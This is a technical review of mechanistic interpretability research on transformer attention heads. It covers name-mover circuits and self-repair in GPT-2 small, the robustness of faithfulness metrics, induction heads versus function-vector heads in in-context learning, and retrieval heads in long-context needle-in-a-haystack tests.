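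**Negative name movers** attend to the same names as the name movers but make the model less likely to predict them. They scored 98% on the copying test when the sign of their output was reversed. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge the model's predictions, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general account of one of them, head 10.7, which suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict.

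None of these groups is used only for this task. When a sequence of random tokens was repeated, most of the name movers, including the negative and backup ones, also affected the next-token prediction. The map also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the wrong name scored higher than the right one.

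### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. One is *faithfulness*, a form of sufficiency, which requires the circuit alone to do about as well as the whole model. To test it, they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, using averages over three-name sentences from the same template. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of the original. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model, so it would score better on faithfulness alone even though it lacks known parts.

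*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. If F is the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K a set of heads removed from both, then

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Incompleteness was small when K was a random set or one of the groups in the table, whereas the smaller circuit did badly even on those. But when Wang and colleagues searched head by head for the most damaging sets, they found some with an incompleteness of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

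*Minimality* requires every head to matter in some condition. For instance, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24 with all four S-inhibition heads removed, and keeping any one of them raised it to between 0.43 and 1.01. Every head passed, but passing required an effect of only 1% of the original logit difference.

If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the share of wrong choices rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. These results are good evidence for the algorithm but weaker evidence for which heads perform each step. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

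### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found other heads writing the answer. The eight backup name movers are the heads whose effect exceeded 2%, an arbitrary cut-off. Before the removal, half of them already behaved much like name movers, and the rest attended to both names or mainly to John. The negative name movers also changed, and head 10.7 began to favour the right name.

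Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used their own prompts to measure how the backups take over from the name movers. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by another 0.57, so the backups had been making up for a good part of the loss.

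Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair in GPT-2 came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Dropout may have contributed there, but it can't be the general explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without it. McGrath's team removed attention layers one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

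Whole layers are large parts to remove, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared what happened to the logit of the correct next token with what the head had been adding to it directly:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found some self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied so much from token to token that they doubted any single figure could summarise it. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

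Some of this repair comes from normalization rather than from backup heads. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect. They also found that the backup name movers copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been ablated, so "backup" describes their role in this task better than their general function.

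*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that nothing switches on when a head is ablated. If a later component always opposes an earlier one in proportion to its signal, removing the signal also removes the opposition, and the result looks like repair. Ablation compares only two points, signal present and signal gone, so it can't distinguish a switch from a proportional response. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal of two name movers in steps, from its normal value to the value it would have if the names were exchanged. Of the ten later heads they tested, seven responded roughly linearly, all in the compensating direction. The intermediate steps show that the response is smooth, though other smooth curves might fit as well. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but they also found that the backups' response grew as more name movers were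 removed, which fits a proportional response better than a switch.

On either account, the name movers clearly have a role, since they write most of the answer in the intact model, even though removing them barely hurts performance. McGrath and colleagues suggest that models may be especially likely to compensate for the loss of important components. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the search for circuits, because the compensation is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. They expect mistakes mainly about borderline components.

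One remedy is to ablate each candidate head twice, once with the name movers in place and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. With this method, Gong and colleagues separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. But the researcher must already know which components to remove, in this case the name movers.

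### How the score depends on the method

The figure of 87% for faithfulness also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied the test:

- **Heads or connections.** Wang and colleagues described a circuit of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating only the connections outside the circuit gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to their hypothesis.
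- **The replacement value.** Activations from a random three-name sentence gave lower scores than averages over many such sentences. With averages, the score rose as the number of sentences grew.
- **Token positions.** The original test kept each head active only at the positions where the circuit uses it. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues ignored positions and kept the circuit's heads active throughout the sentence.
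- **The order of averaging.** Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score on the real data too.

Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a circuit made of connections should be tested on connections. Other choices, such as the type of ablation, change what the circuit has to do. Under zero ablation, the circuit itself must supply the information that the next word should be a name, whereas under mean ablation over similar sentences, it only has to choose between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers can't call a circuit the best one for a set of prompts without also specifying the ablation.

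The same kind of ablation can distort one head more than another. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that replacing head 9.6 with its average pushed it outside the range between its two normal values on 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

### Other sentences and other models

Faithfulness varies widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that it was higher when the subject came first ("When John and Mary went") than when it came second. On individual prompts, the circuit often recovered far too much or too little of the logit difference, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent. The 87% average is therefore partly a result of these errors cancelling out.

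A circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes, which is a harder test. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) assembled 60,000 prompts to test this, and the model got 640 of them wrong. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on about 99% of the prompts but reproduce none of its errors.

Evidence from other models suggests that the broad strategy is more common than this arrangement of heads. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that wrote directly to the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for a shared signal rather than matching heads in three sizes of GPT-2 and one model each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In all six models, flipping a small set of directions in the residual stream at the end of the sentence reversed the choice of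 name. Flipping only one direction, the average difference between the two kinds of sentence, reversed the choice partly in GPT-2 small and hardly at all in the others.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compared individual heads in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, it identified the head for which replacing the output with an average most weakened the preference for the right name. These three heads all attended strongly from the end of the sentence to the second mention of the repeated name, as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small do. But they also lowered that name's logit directly, whereas the S-inhibition heads work through the name movers' queries.

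## Learning a task from examples in the prompt

If a prompt reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model will usually continue with "Cairo", although the prompt never mentions capitals. Researchers call this few-shot learning, or in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from its context while its weights stay the same. The two main explanations involve different attention heads. In one, the model relies on induction heads, which also help GPT-2 small pick the right name. In the other, it relies on heads that carry a compact summary of the task, called a function vector.

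### How an induction head works

After A B … A, an induction head promotes B. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, the mechanism has two steps:

1. At "Dursley", a previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information from "Mrs". The residual stream at "Dursley" now holds a record that "Mrs" came before.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches that record. The head puts its weight on "Dursley", copies the content there and raises the logit of "Dursley" as the next token.

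The second head depends on the first head's output, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore identifies induction heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

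### The case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, even in large models. They did not measure it mainly by few-shot tasks. They used the model's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, and compared an early position in the text with a late one:

token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

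A large difference means the extra context helps the model predict. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never developed induction heads, and their token-loss difference stayed small. The multi-layer models' predictions also changed in line with the hypothesis. They improved on repeated phrases such as "The Dursleys" but got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

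Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction easier. In the new version, each key is a mixture of the keys at the current and previous positions:

new kⱼ = α kⱼ + (1 − α) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own α between 0 and 1 and can now match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, the token-loss difference also rose in one-layer models, and it rose earlier than before in deeper ones.

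The most direct evidence came from ablation. In small models without MLP layers, almost all of the token-loss difference seemed to depend on induction heads. The evidence was weaker in small models with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, so they relied on the timing and a few striking examples. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model copied repeated random tokens and also attended to the matching word in a translation. Such heads might match on meaning as well as exact tokens. The researchers called their case for large models preliminary, partly because the models could have developed other mechanisms at the same time as induction heads, when they learned to combine layers.

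Later work supports the causal claim in a much simpler setting. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a network whose behaviour on a minimal task depends on 19 quantities. Three of them grew during training and together formed an induction head, which caused the loss to fall. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, training went much the same way.

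In full language models, copying is less concentrated. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five clearest induction heads in each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's benefit from repetition, so other heads evidently copy as well.

### Function vectors

Copying can't explain "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that tell the rest of the model which task to do. They chose heads by their effect on the answer instead of their attention pattern:

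1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers within the examples, so that a prompt might read "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:".
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1.
4. Measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes.

If h is the head, its score is

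score(h) = P(answer | shuffled prompt, h replaced) − P(answer | shuffled prompt)

This is activation patching with an average instead of a single saved activation. The average covers prompts about many different countries, so it can encode the task of naming capitals but not the specific answer, Cairo.

Todd and colleagues averaged each head's score over all their tasks and kept the highest-scoring heads, 10 out of 448 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. To test a vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, at a layer about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation.

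| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added | No examples | No examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test included only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples, so these figures show how much of that ability the vector restored. The choice of heads mattered, since accuracy without examples reached only 9.5% when the researchers instead added the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream at that layer.

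The vectors also worked in prompts unlike those they came from. After a phrase such as "The word 'fast', means", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

### Instructions or answers?

Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector works only by making a class of answers, such as the names of capitals, more likely. They first read the vectors with the logit lens. The vector for capitals decoded to words such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", but the one for French translation decoded to meaningless fragments. They then built substitute vectors that matched the originals' 100 most probable decoded tokens. For antonyms, the substitute reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. The top decoded tokens therefore leave out much of what makes the vector work.

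The original vectors also had little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later components must process them. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 2B on an abstract ABA pattern. Adding a function vector scaled up 25 times raised accuracy without examples from 1% to 86%. Ablating nine later heads that read out the answer cut this to 13%, so the vector could select the rule but depended on later components to apply it.

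Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for the answers themselves inside six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 12 tasks. The vectors in this study are differences between the average residual stream with examples and without them, rather than sums of head outputs. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector produced the right answer more than 10% of the time, even though the logit lens placed that answer among the ten highest-scoring tokens in no more than 10% of cases at any layer of the unsteered model. For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the best result from the lens was 5.6%. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation, which later layers carry out.

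Part of that gap may come from the scoring. Steering on capitals counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens was scored only on whether it decoded the answer's first token at the end of the prompt. A model that writes "the city of" before "Paris" passes the first test but may fail the second. Even in the steered runs, the lens found the capital at most 7.8% of the time, although its output after the last layer amounts to the model's own next-token prediction. In five of the ten cases, a small nonlinear probe could recover the answer from the unsteered model, so the answer was present in a form that the lens did not detect.

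### Removing one kind of head while sparing the other

Both explanations had experimental support, but neither group of researchers had compared the two kinds of head directly. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, did so in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head two scores. For induction, they used 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same 50 again:

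induction score = average attention from the second rᵢ to the first rᵢ₊₁

The other score was Todd and colleagues' measure of how far a head restores the right answer in shuffled prompts. In each model, Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and the function vector heads. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

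The induction and function vector scores were still correlated. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score. Ablating induction heads might therefore harm few-shot learning only because some of them also carry function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads and tested it on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. When they chose heads by one score alone, ablating function vector heads reduced performance the most, especially in larger models. Ablating induction heads also reduced it more than ablating random heads, which seemed to confirm that both kinds contribute. As they ablated more heads, however, the two selections overlapped more and their effects converged.

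They then repeated the experiment, but when removing induction heads, they spared any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Most of the apparent role of induction heads in few-shot accuracy had come from heads that scored highly on both measures. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

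The comparison favours function vector heads in one respect, because their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only attention on random text. Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads on 26 tasks and tested them on others, but heads selected for their effect on one set of few-shot tasks are likely to matter for another. Exclusion can't show how much the heads with high scores on both measures contribute by copying, but it does show that large models can do without most of the other induction heads on these tasks.

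### Two measures with one name

Much of the disagreement came from measuring different things. Yin and Steinhardt also calculated the token-loss difference, which Olsson and colleagues had used to measure in-context learning. In models with 345 million parameters or more, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects narrowed as models grew. This was the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads.

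Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same contrast in three new models, each with the depth of a standard 3-billion-parameter model. Their measurements of loss at each position help explain the contrast. Removing function vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount at most positions, so the increase largely cancels out when the loss at one position is subtracted from the loss at another. Removing induction heads did more harm later in the text, presumably because a longer text offers more to copy.

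One of the three models was a standard transformer. Kapl and colleagues made the second deeper during training by duplicating its layers, and the third ran some of its layers twice. When they removed larger numbers of induction heads, the second and third models lost more than the standard one on both measures. In the model with duplicated layers, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two early heads. How much a model relies on induction heads may therefore depend on how developers build it, though the researchers trained only one model of each type.

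### Does one kind of head develop from the other?

The two kinds of head are also connected during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept improving long afterwards.

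Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help models develop the more effective function vector mechanism. Alternatively, function vector heads may do both jobs throughout training, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. However, removing function vector heads with low induction scores still reduced few-shot accuracy considerably, and the drop should have been smaller if function vector heads relied on induction.

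If models must learn induction before they can learn few-shot tasks, a model that never learns to copy well should be bad at those tasks. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with no training signal from the 31.7% of tokens it could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair. The model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences, and only one of its 128 heads reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying in a shorter run, so the drop was due to the kind of token left out rather than the amount of data lost.

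The altered model still developed few-shot learning, averaging 19.5% on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming capitals, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues kept the right answer out of the examples, the altered model did better than the ordinary one, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%. Function vector heads still formed and remained important. The token-loss difference got worse over training in the altered model, and its sudden rise in the ordinary model disappeared when the researchers counted only tokens that copying could not predict.

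The sudden appearance of strong induction heads thus doesn't seem necessary for learning tasks of this kind. Induction heads could still play a weaker role, since the altered model kept some heads with the induction attention pattern. The accuracies are also low, and the main comparison uses one training run of each type.

### Adding induction heads does not add the ability

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried the opposite intervention, training models on extra copying. They mixed snippets into ordinary training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, a snippet preceded about half of the texts, and this share fell gradually to zero. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation with and without snippets.

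At the two smaller model sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers, but few-shot scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the clearest induction heads in its earlier layers and did best on simple tasks from Todd and colleagues.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the strongest induction heads in each layer. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on those simple tasks. The figures in brackets show the change when the same number of randomly chosen heads were removed instead.

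| Model size | Natural text only | With copying snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −4.9% (+7.3%) |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) |
| 1 billion | −19.5% (−4.0%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |

Removing induction heads did more harm in the models trained only on natural text than in those given extra practice. Sabry and Belz infer that the extra practice produced redundant heads that the models depended on less. If so, an attention pattern that looks like induction is poor evidence of how much a head contributes.

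The size of that contrast is uncertain. Removing random heads improved the smallest model by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. The order reverses at 0.5 billion parameters when the random controls are taken into account, because removing induction heads does 10.4 points more damage than removing random heads with natural text and 14.1 points more with snippets. Sabry and Belz also did not spare heads with high function vector scores, so some of the damage in every model may have come from heads that act as both induction heads and function vector heads.

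## Finding a detail in a long text

A model that answers a question about a long contract may have to find one clause among thousands of words and repeat it accurately. To test this, researchers hide a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and ask the model about it. In one common version, the needle is that the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this needle-in-a-haystack test to look for attention heads that copy the needle into the answer. They called these retrieval heads.

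### Counting copied tokens

A head counts as copying a token if the position with its largest attention weight is inside the needle and holds the very token that the model is generating. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and gₕ is the set of tokens that head h copies, then

retrieval score(h) = |gₕ ∩ k| / |k|

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", each word is one token, and the model repeats it in full. As the model writes "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park", one head attends most to the same word in the needle. For the other three words, it attends to the start of the text. It has copied three of the six tokens, so its score is 0.5.

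Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. The models they examined came from four families. In each model, about 3–6% of heads qualified, and 45–73% scored zero.

The score measures where a head attends, not what it contributes. An induction head could also qualify. After the model writes "Dolores", such a head would attend to "Park" simply because that word followed "Dolores" earlier in the text.

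### Removing the heads

Wu and colleagues then masked the highest-scoring heads and gave the models new needle tests. With 50 heads masked, or about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less harm. When only the strongest retrieval heads were masked, models tended to leave out part of the needle. As more were masked, the models increasingly made up an answer, still in fluent English.

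The damage was also fairly specific. In Mistral 7B, masking retrieval heads lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. Masking made little difference when the model answered exam questions directly from what it already knew, but it hurt performance when the model reasoned step by step, probably because the model then has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

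Later experiments had similar results. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, masked 87 heads in OLMo 2 7B, which reduced accuracy on the needle test from 100% to zero. Masking 87 random heads had no effect. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) tested a model that reads both text and images. Masking the heads identified in contexts of 8,000 tokens reduced accuracy in contexts of more than 100,000 tokens to 9.1% for text and zero for images.

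Even a single head may be too coarse a unit for locating this capacity. Most current models encode position by rotating pairs of dimensions in each query and key as the position increases, some quickly and some slowly. When Bayram zeroed the 32 slowest-rotating of the 128 dimensions in the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 18%, whereas it stayed at 98% when 32 random dimensions were zeroed.

### Different heads for different tokens

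An average score doesn't show how a head's activity varies within an answer. Wu and colleagues had found that 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B were active in every test, while weaker ones copied only certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park". In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore scored each head at every generated token, as 1 if it was copying from the needle and 0 if not. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were active at a typical token, but 238 of the 1,024 were active at some point. The sets of active heads at two consecutive tokens had an average overlap of only 0.28, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either.

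Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with a fixed list of the heads that scored highest on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap was 0.35 with the top 20 heads and 0.12 with the top 100. They concluded that the active heads do not simply rotate within a somewhat larger fixed pool.

Their figures suggest the opposite. If 13 heads are active and the list has 100, the overlap is at most 13/100, even when every active head is on the list. The last column of the table gives this maximum for each model.

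| Model | Heads active at least once | Average active per token | Overlap with top 100 | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 238 of 1,024 | 13.0 | 0.124 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 149 of 672 | 9.7 | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 415 of 1,152 | 20.2 | 0.180 | 0.202 |
| Llama 2 13B | 172 of 1,600 | 6.2 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| Phi-4 mini | 176 of 768 | 6.1 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

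In all five models, about 90% or more of the heads active at a given token came from the same 100 heads. The active heads change from token to token, but mostly within this stable minority.

### Can other heads take over?

To test whether the active heads are replaceable, Lin and colleagues ran the model normally at each step, noted which heads were copying, and discarded the token it generated. They then masked those heads and generated the token again. Accuracy on the needle test collapsed at almost every length and depth. Masking the same number of heads from the top of the fixed list, or at random, reduced accuracy much less.

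This comparison was bound to favour the active heads somewhat, because the researchers chose them at each step for attending to the right token. When only about 13 heads from the fixed list were masked, some of the heads active at a given token would usually have remained unmasked. The needle was also a long random string, and a single wrong character counted as failure.

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues looked for compensation by masking increasing numbers of the active heads in Llama 3.1 8B. As they masked more, other heads began to attend to the needle. With five or more masked, an average of between 4.5 and 7 heads from the fixed top 20 did so at the peak. This resembles the self-repair in GPT-2 small, but here it was not enough to keep accuracy from falling from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were masked.

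These results are compatible with a fixed map if it shows what heads can do. The weights stay the same throughout an answer, so a head that copies "Dolores" but not "sandwich" is responding to different inputs. A ranking by average score omits the conditions under which each head acts, and a head that rarely acts may matter a great deal when it does. These conditions seem to be systematic, since Lin and colleagues trained a probe that predicted fairly accurately from the model's final hidden state which heads were active.

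Knowing which heads were active helped only modestly. Lin and colleagues used five heads at a time to select relevant text for questions that require combining several facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads chosen at each step scored 0.56, compared with 0.51 for a fixed five. In Llama 3.2 3B, the fixed heads did better, and in the other three models the difference was less than 0.02.

### Finding without copying

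A reader asked whether a contract allows early termination might find the relevant clause and answer "yes", without copying a word of it. A head that helped a model do this could score zero on Wu and colleagues' measure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, raised this objection and proposed a score that ignores the answer altogether. It adds up the attention from the question to the relevant passage:

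query-focused score(h) = (1 / |q|) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

Here i ranges over the tokens of the question q, j over the tokens of the relevant passage, and Aᵢⱼ is the head's attention weight from i to j. Zhang and colleagues averaged the score over 70 questions about long chat histories, a more natural task than needle tests.

In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads on this score were also in the top 32 on the original score. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the 32 original retrieval heads did much less harm, even though the original score came from that test.

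Zhang and colleagues also used each set of heads to pick out relevant passages from chat histories. With Llama 3.1 8B, the query-focused heads found 85.6% of them, the original retrieval heads 81.5% and random heads 59.8%. This test favours the query-focused heads, because they were chosen using the same kind of attention that the test uses to rank passages. Heads chosen by applying the new score to needle tests found 83.4%, so part of the improvement came from the more natural data.

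Other ways of choosing heads also disagree. Bayram found that two versions of the copying score shared only 22% of their heads in Qwen 2.5 7B. None of the top eight heads that *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) chose in Llama 3.1 8B was among the top eight on the needle test. Whether a head counts as a retrieval head therefore depends on the score used. The scores may partly capture different stages of the task, since one measures attention while the model reads the question and the other measures it while the model writes the answer.

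Literal copying is also not clearly separate from retrieval by meaning. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 16 heads in Llama 3.1 8B by their attention from a question to its answer, and they describe these heads as matching tokens, much as induction heads do. Yet when the question and needle had no words in common, the heads still led the model to the needle far more often than a search for shared words did. This may be because they match related meanings in the residual stream as well as identical words.

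A model can also find the right passage and still give the wrong answer. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 8B to trace a path through a long list of links, looking up the next link at each step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The query-focused heads still ranked the right link among the top 5% at most steps, but the share of their attention going to it fell sharply. When Ye and colleagues used these heads to select tokens and then increased every head's attention to those tokens, the model did better on several long-text benchmarks. The heads evidently carried useful information that the rest of the model was not fully using.

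### Training and redesigning models around these heads

If retrieval heads retrieve information, as their name suggests, they should be useful for building better models. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) generated pairs of answers to ordinary chat prompts, one from the intact model and one from a copy with its retrieval heads masked. They then trained the model to prefer the intact model's answers. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of long-text tasks at 128,000 tokens rose from 46.40 to 48.68.

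Masking the same number of other heads in the copy instead still raised the score to 47.19, so about a third of the gain did not depend on retrieval heads. The advantage of masking retrieval heads was largest in ranking passages and citing sources. On the simple recall tasks, which are closest to the needle test, masking other heads scored higher, 96.69 against 95.44, although the untrained model already scored 95.13. In Qwen3 8B at the same length, masking random heads worked slightly better overall. Ma and Okazaki attribute the weaker result to retrieval being less concentrated in that model.

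Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, went further and rebuilt a model around its important heads. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Linear attention takes less because it keeps a running summary of fixed size, but it is worse at recalling exact details. Tan and colleagues used activation and path patching to rank the 448 heads of Qwen3 1.7B, and found that only 29 were critical for retrieval. They kept ordinary attention in a quarter of the heads, converted the rest to linear attention, and retrained the model. The table shows accuracy at finding a single needle for different ways of choosing that quarter.

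| Choice of heads that keep ordinary attention | 16,000–32,000 tokens | 64,000–256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6% | 62.6% |
| Random within each layer | 87.1% | 65.3% |
| Random across the whole model | 59.4% | 33.0% |
| Highest-ranked within each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% |
| Highest-ranked across the whole model | 98.7% | 81.7% |

Choosing the highest-ranked heads across the whole model clearly worked best. But when each layer kept a fixed share of its heads, choosing them by rank beat choosing them at random by only 4 points at shorter lengths and not at all at longer ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from knowing which layers need ordinary attention, rather than which heads within them.

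A random quarter of the heads would usually include only about a quarter of the critical ones, yet the retrained models still found the needle much of the time. Heads that had not been critical before must have taken over some of the retrieval. The original mapping was a good guide to where retraining would succeed, but retrieval did not have to happen in the heads it identified.

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) examined what happened to the roles when 492 of the 512 attention heads in Llama 3.2 1B were replaced with state-space components, which also summarise the text in a fixed amount of memory. After retraining, 11 of the 20 remaining heads were individually critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 replacements, so most of the critical roles had stayed with the attention heads.

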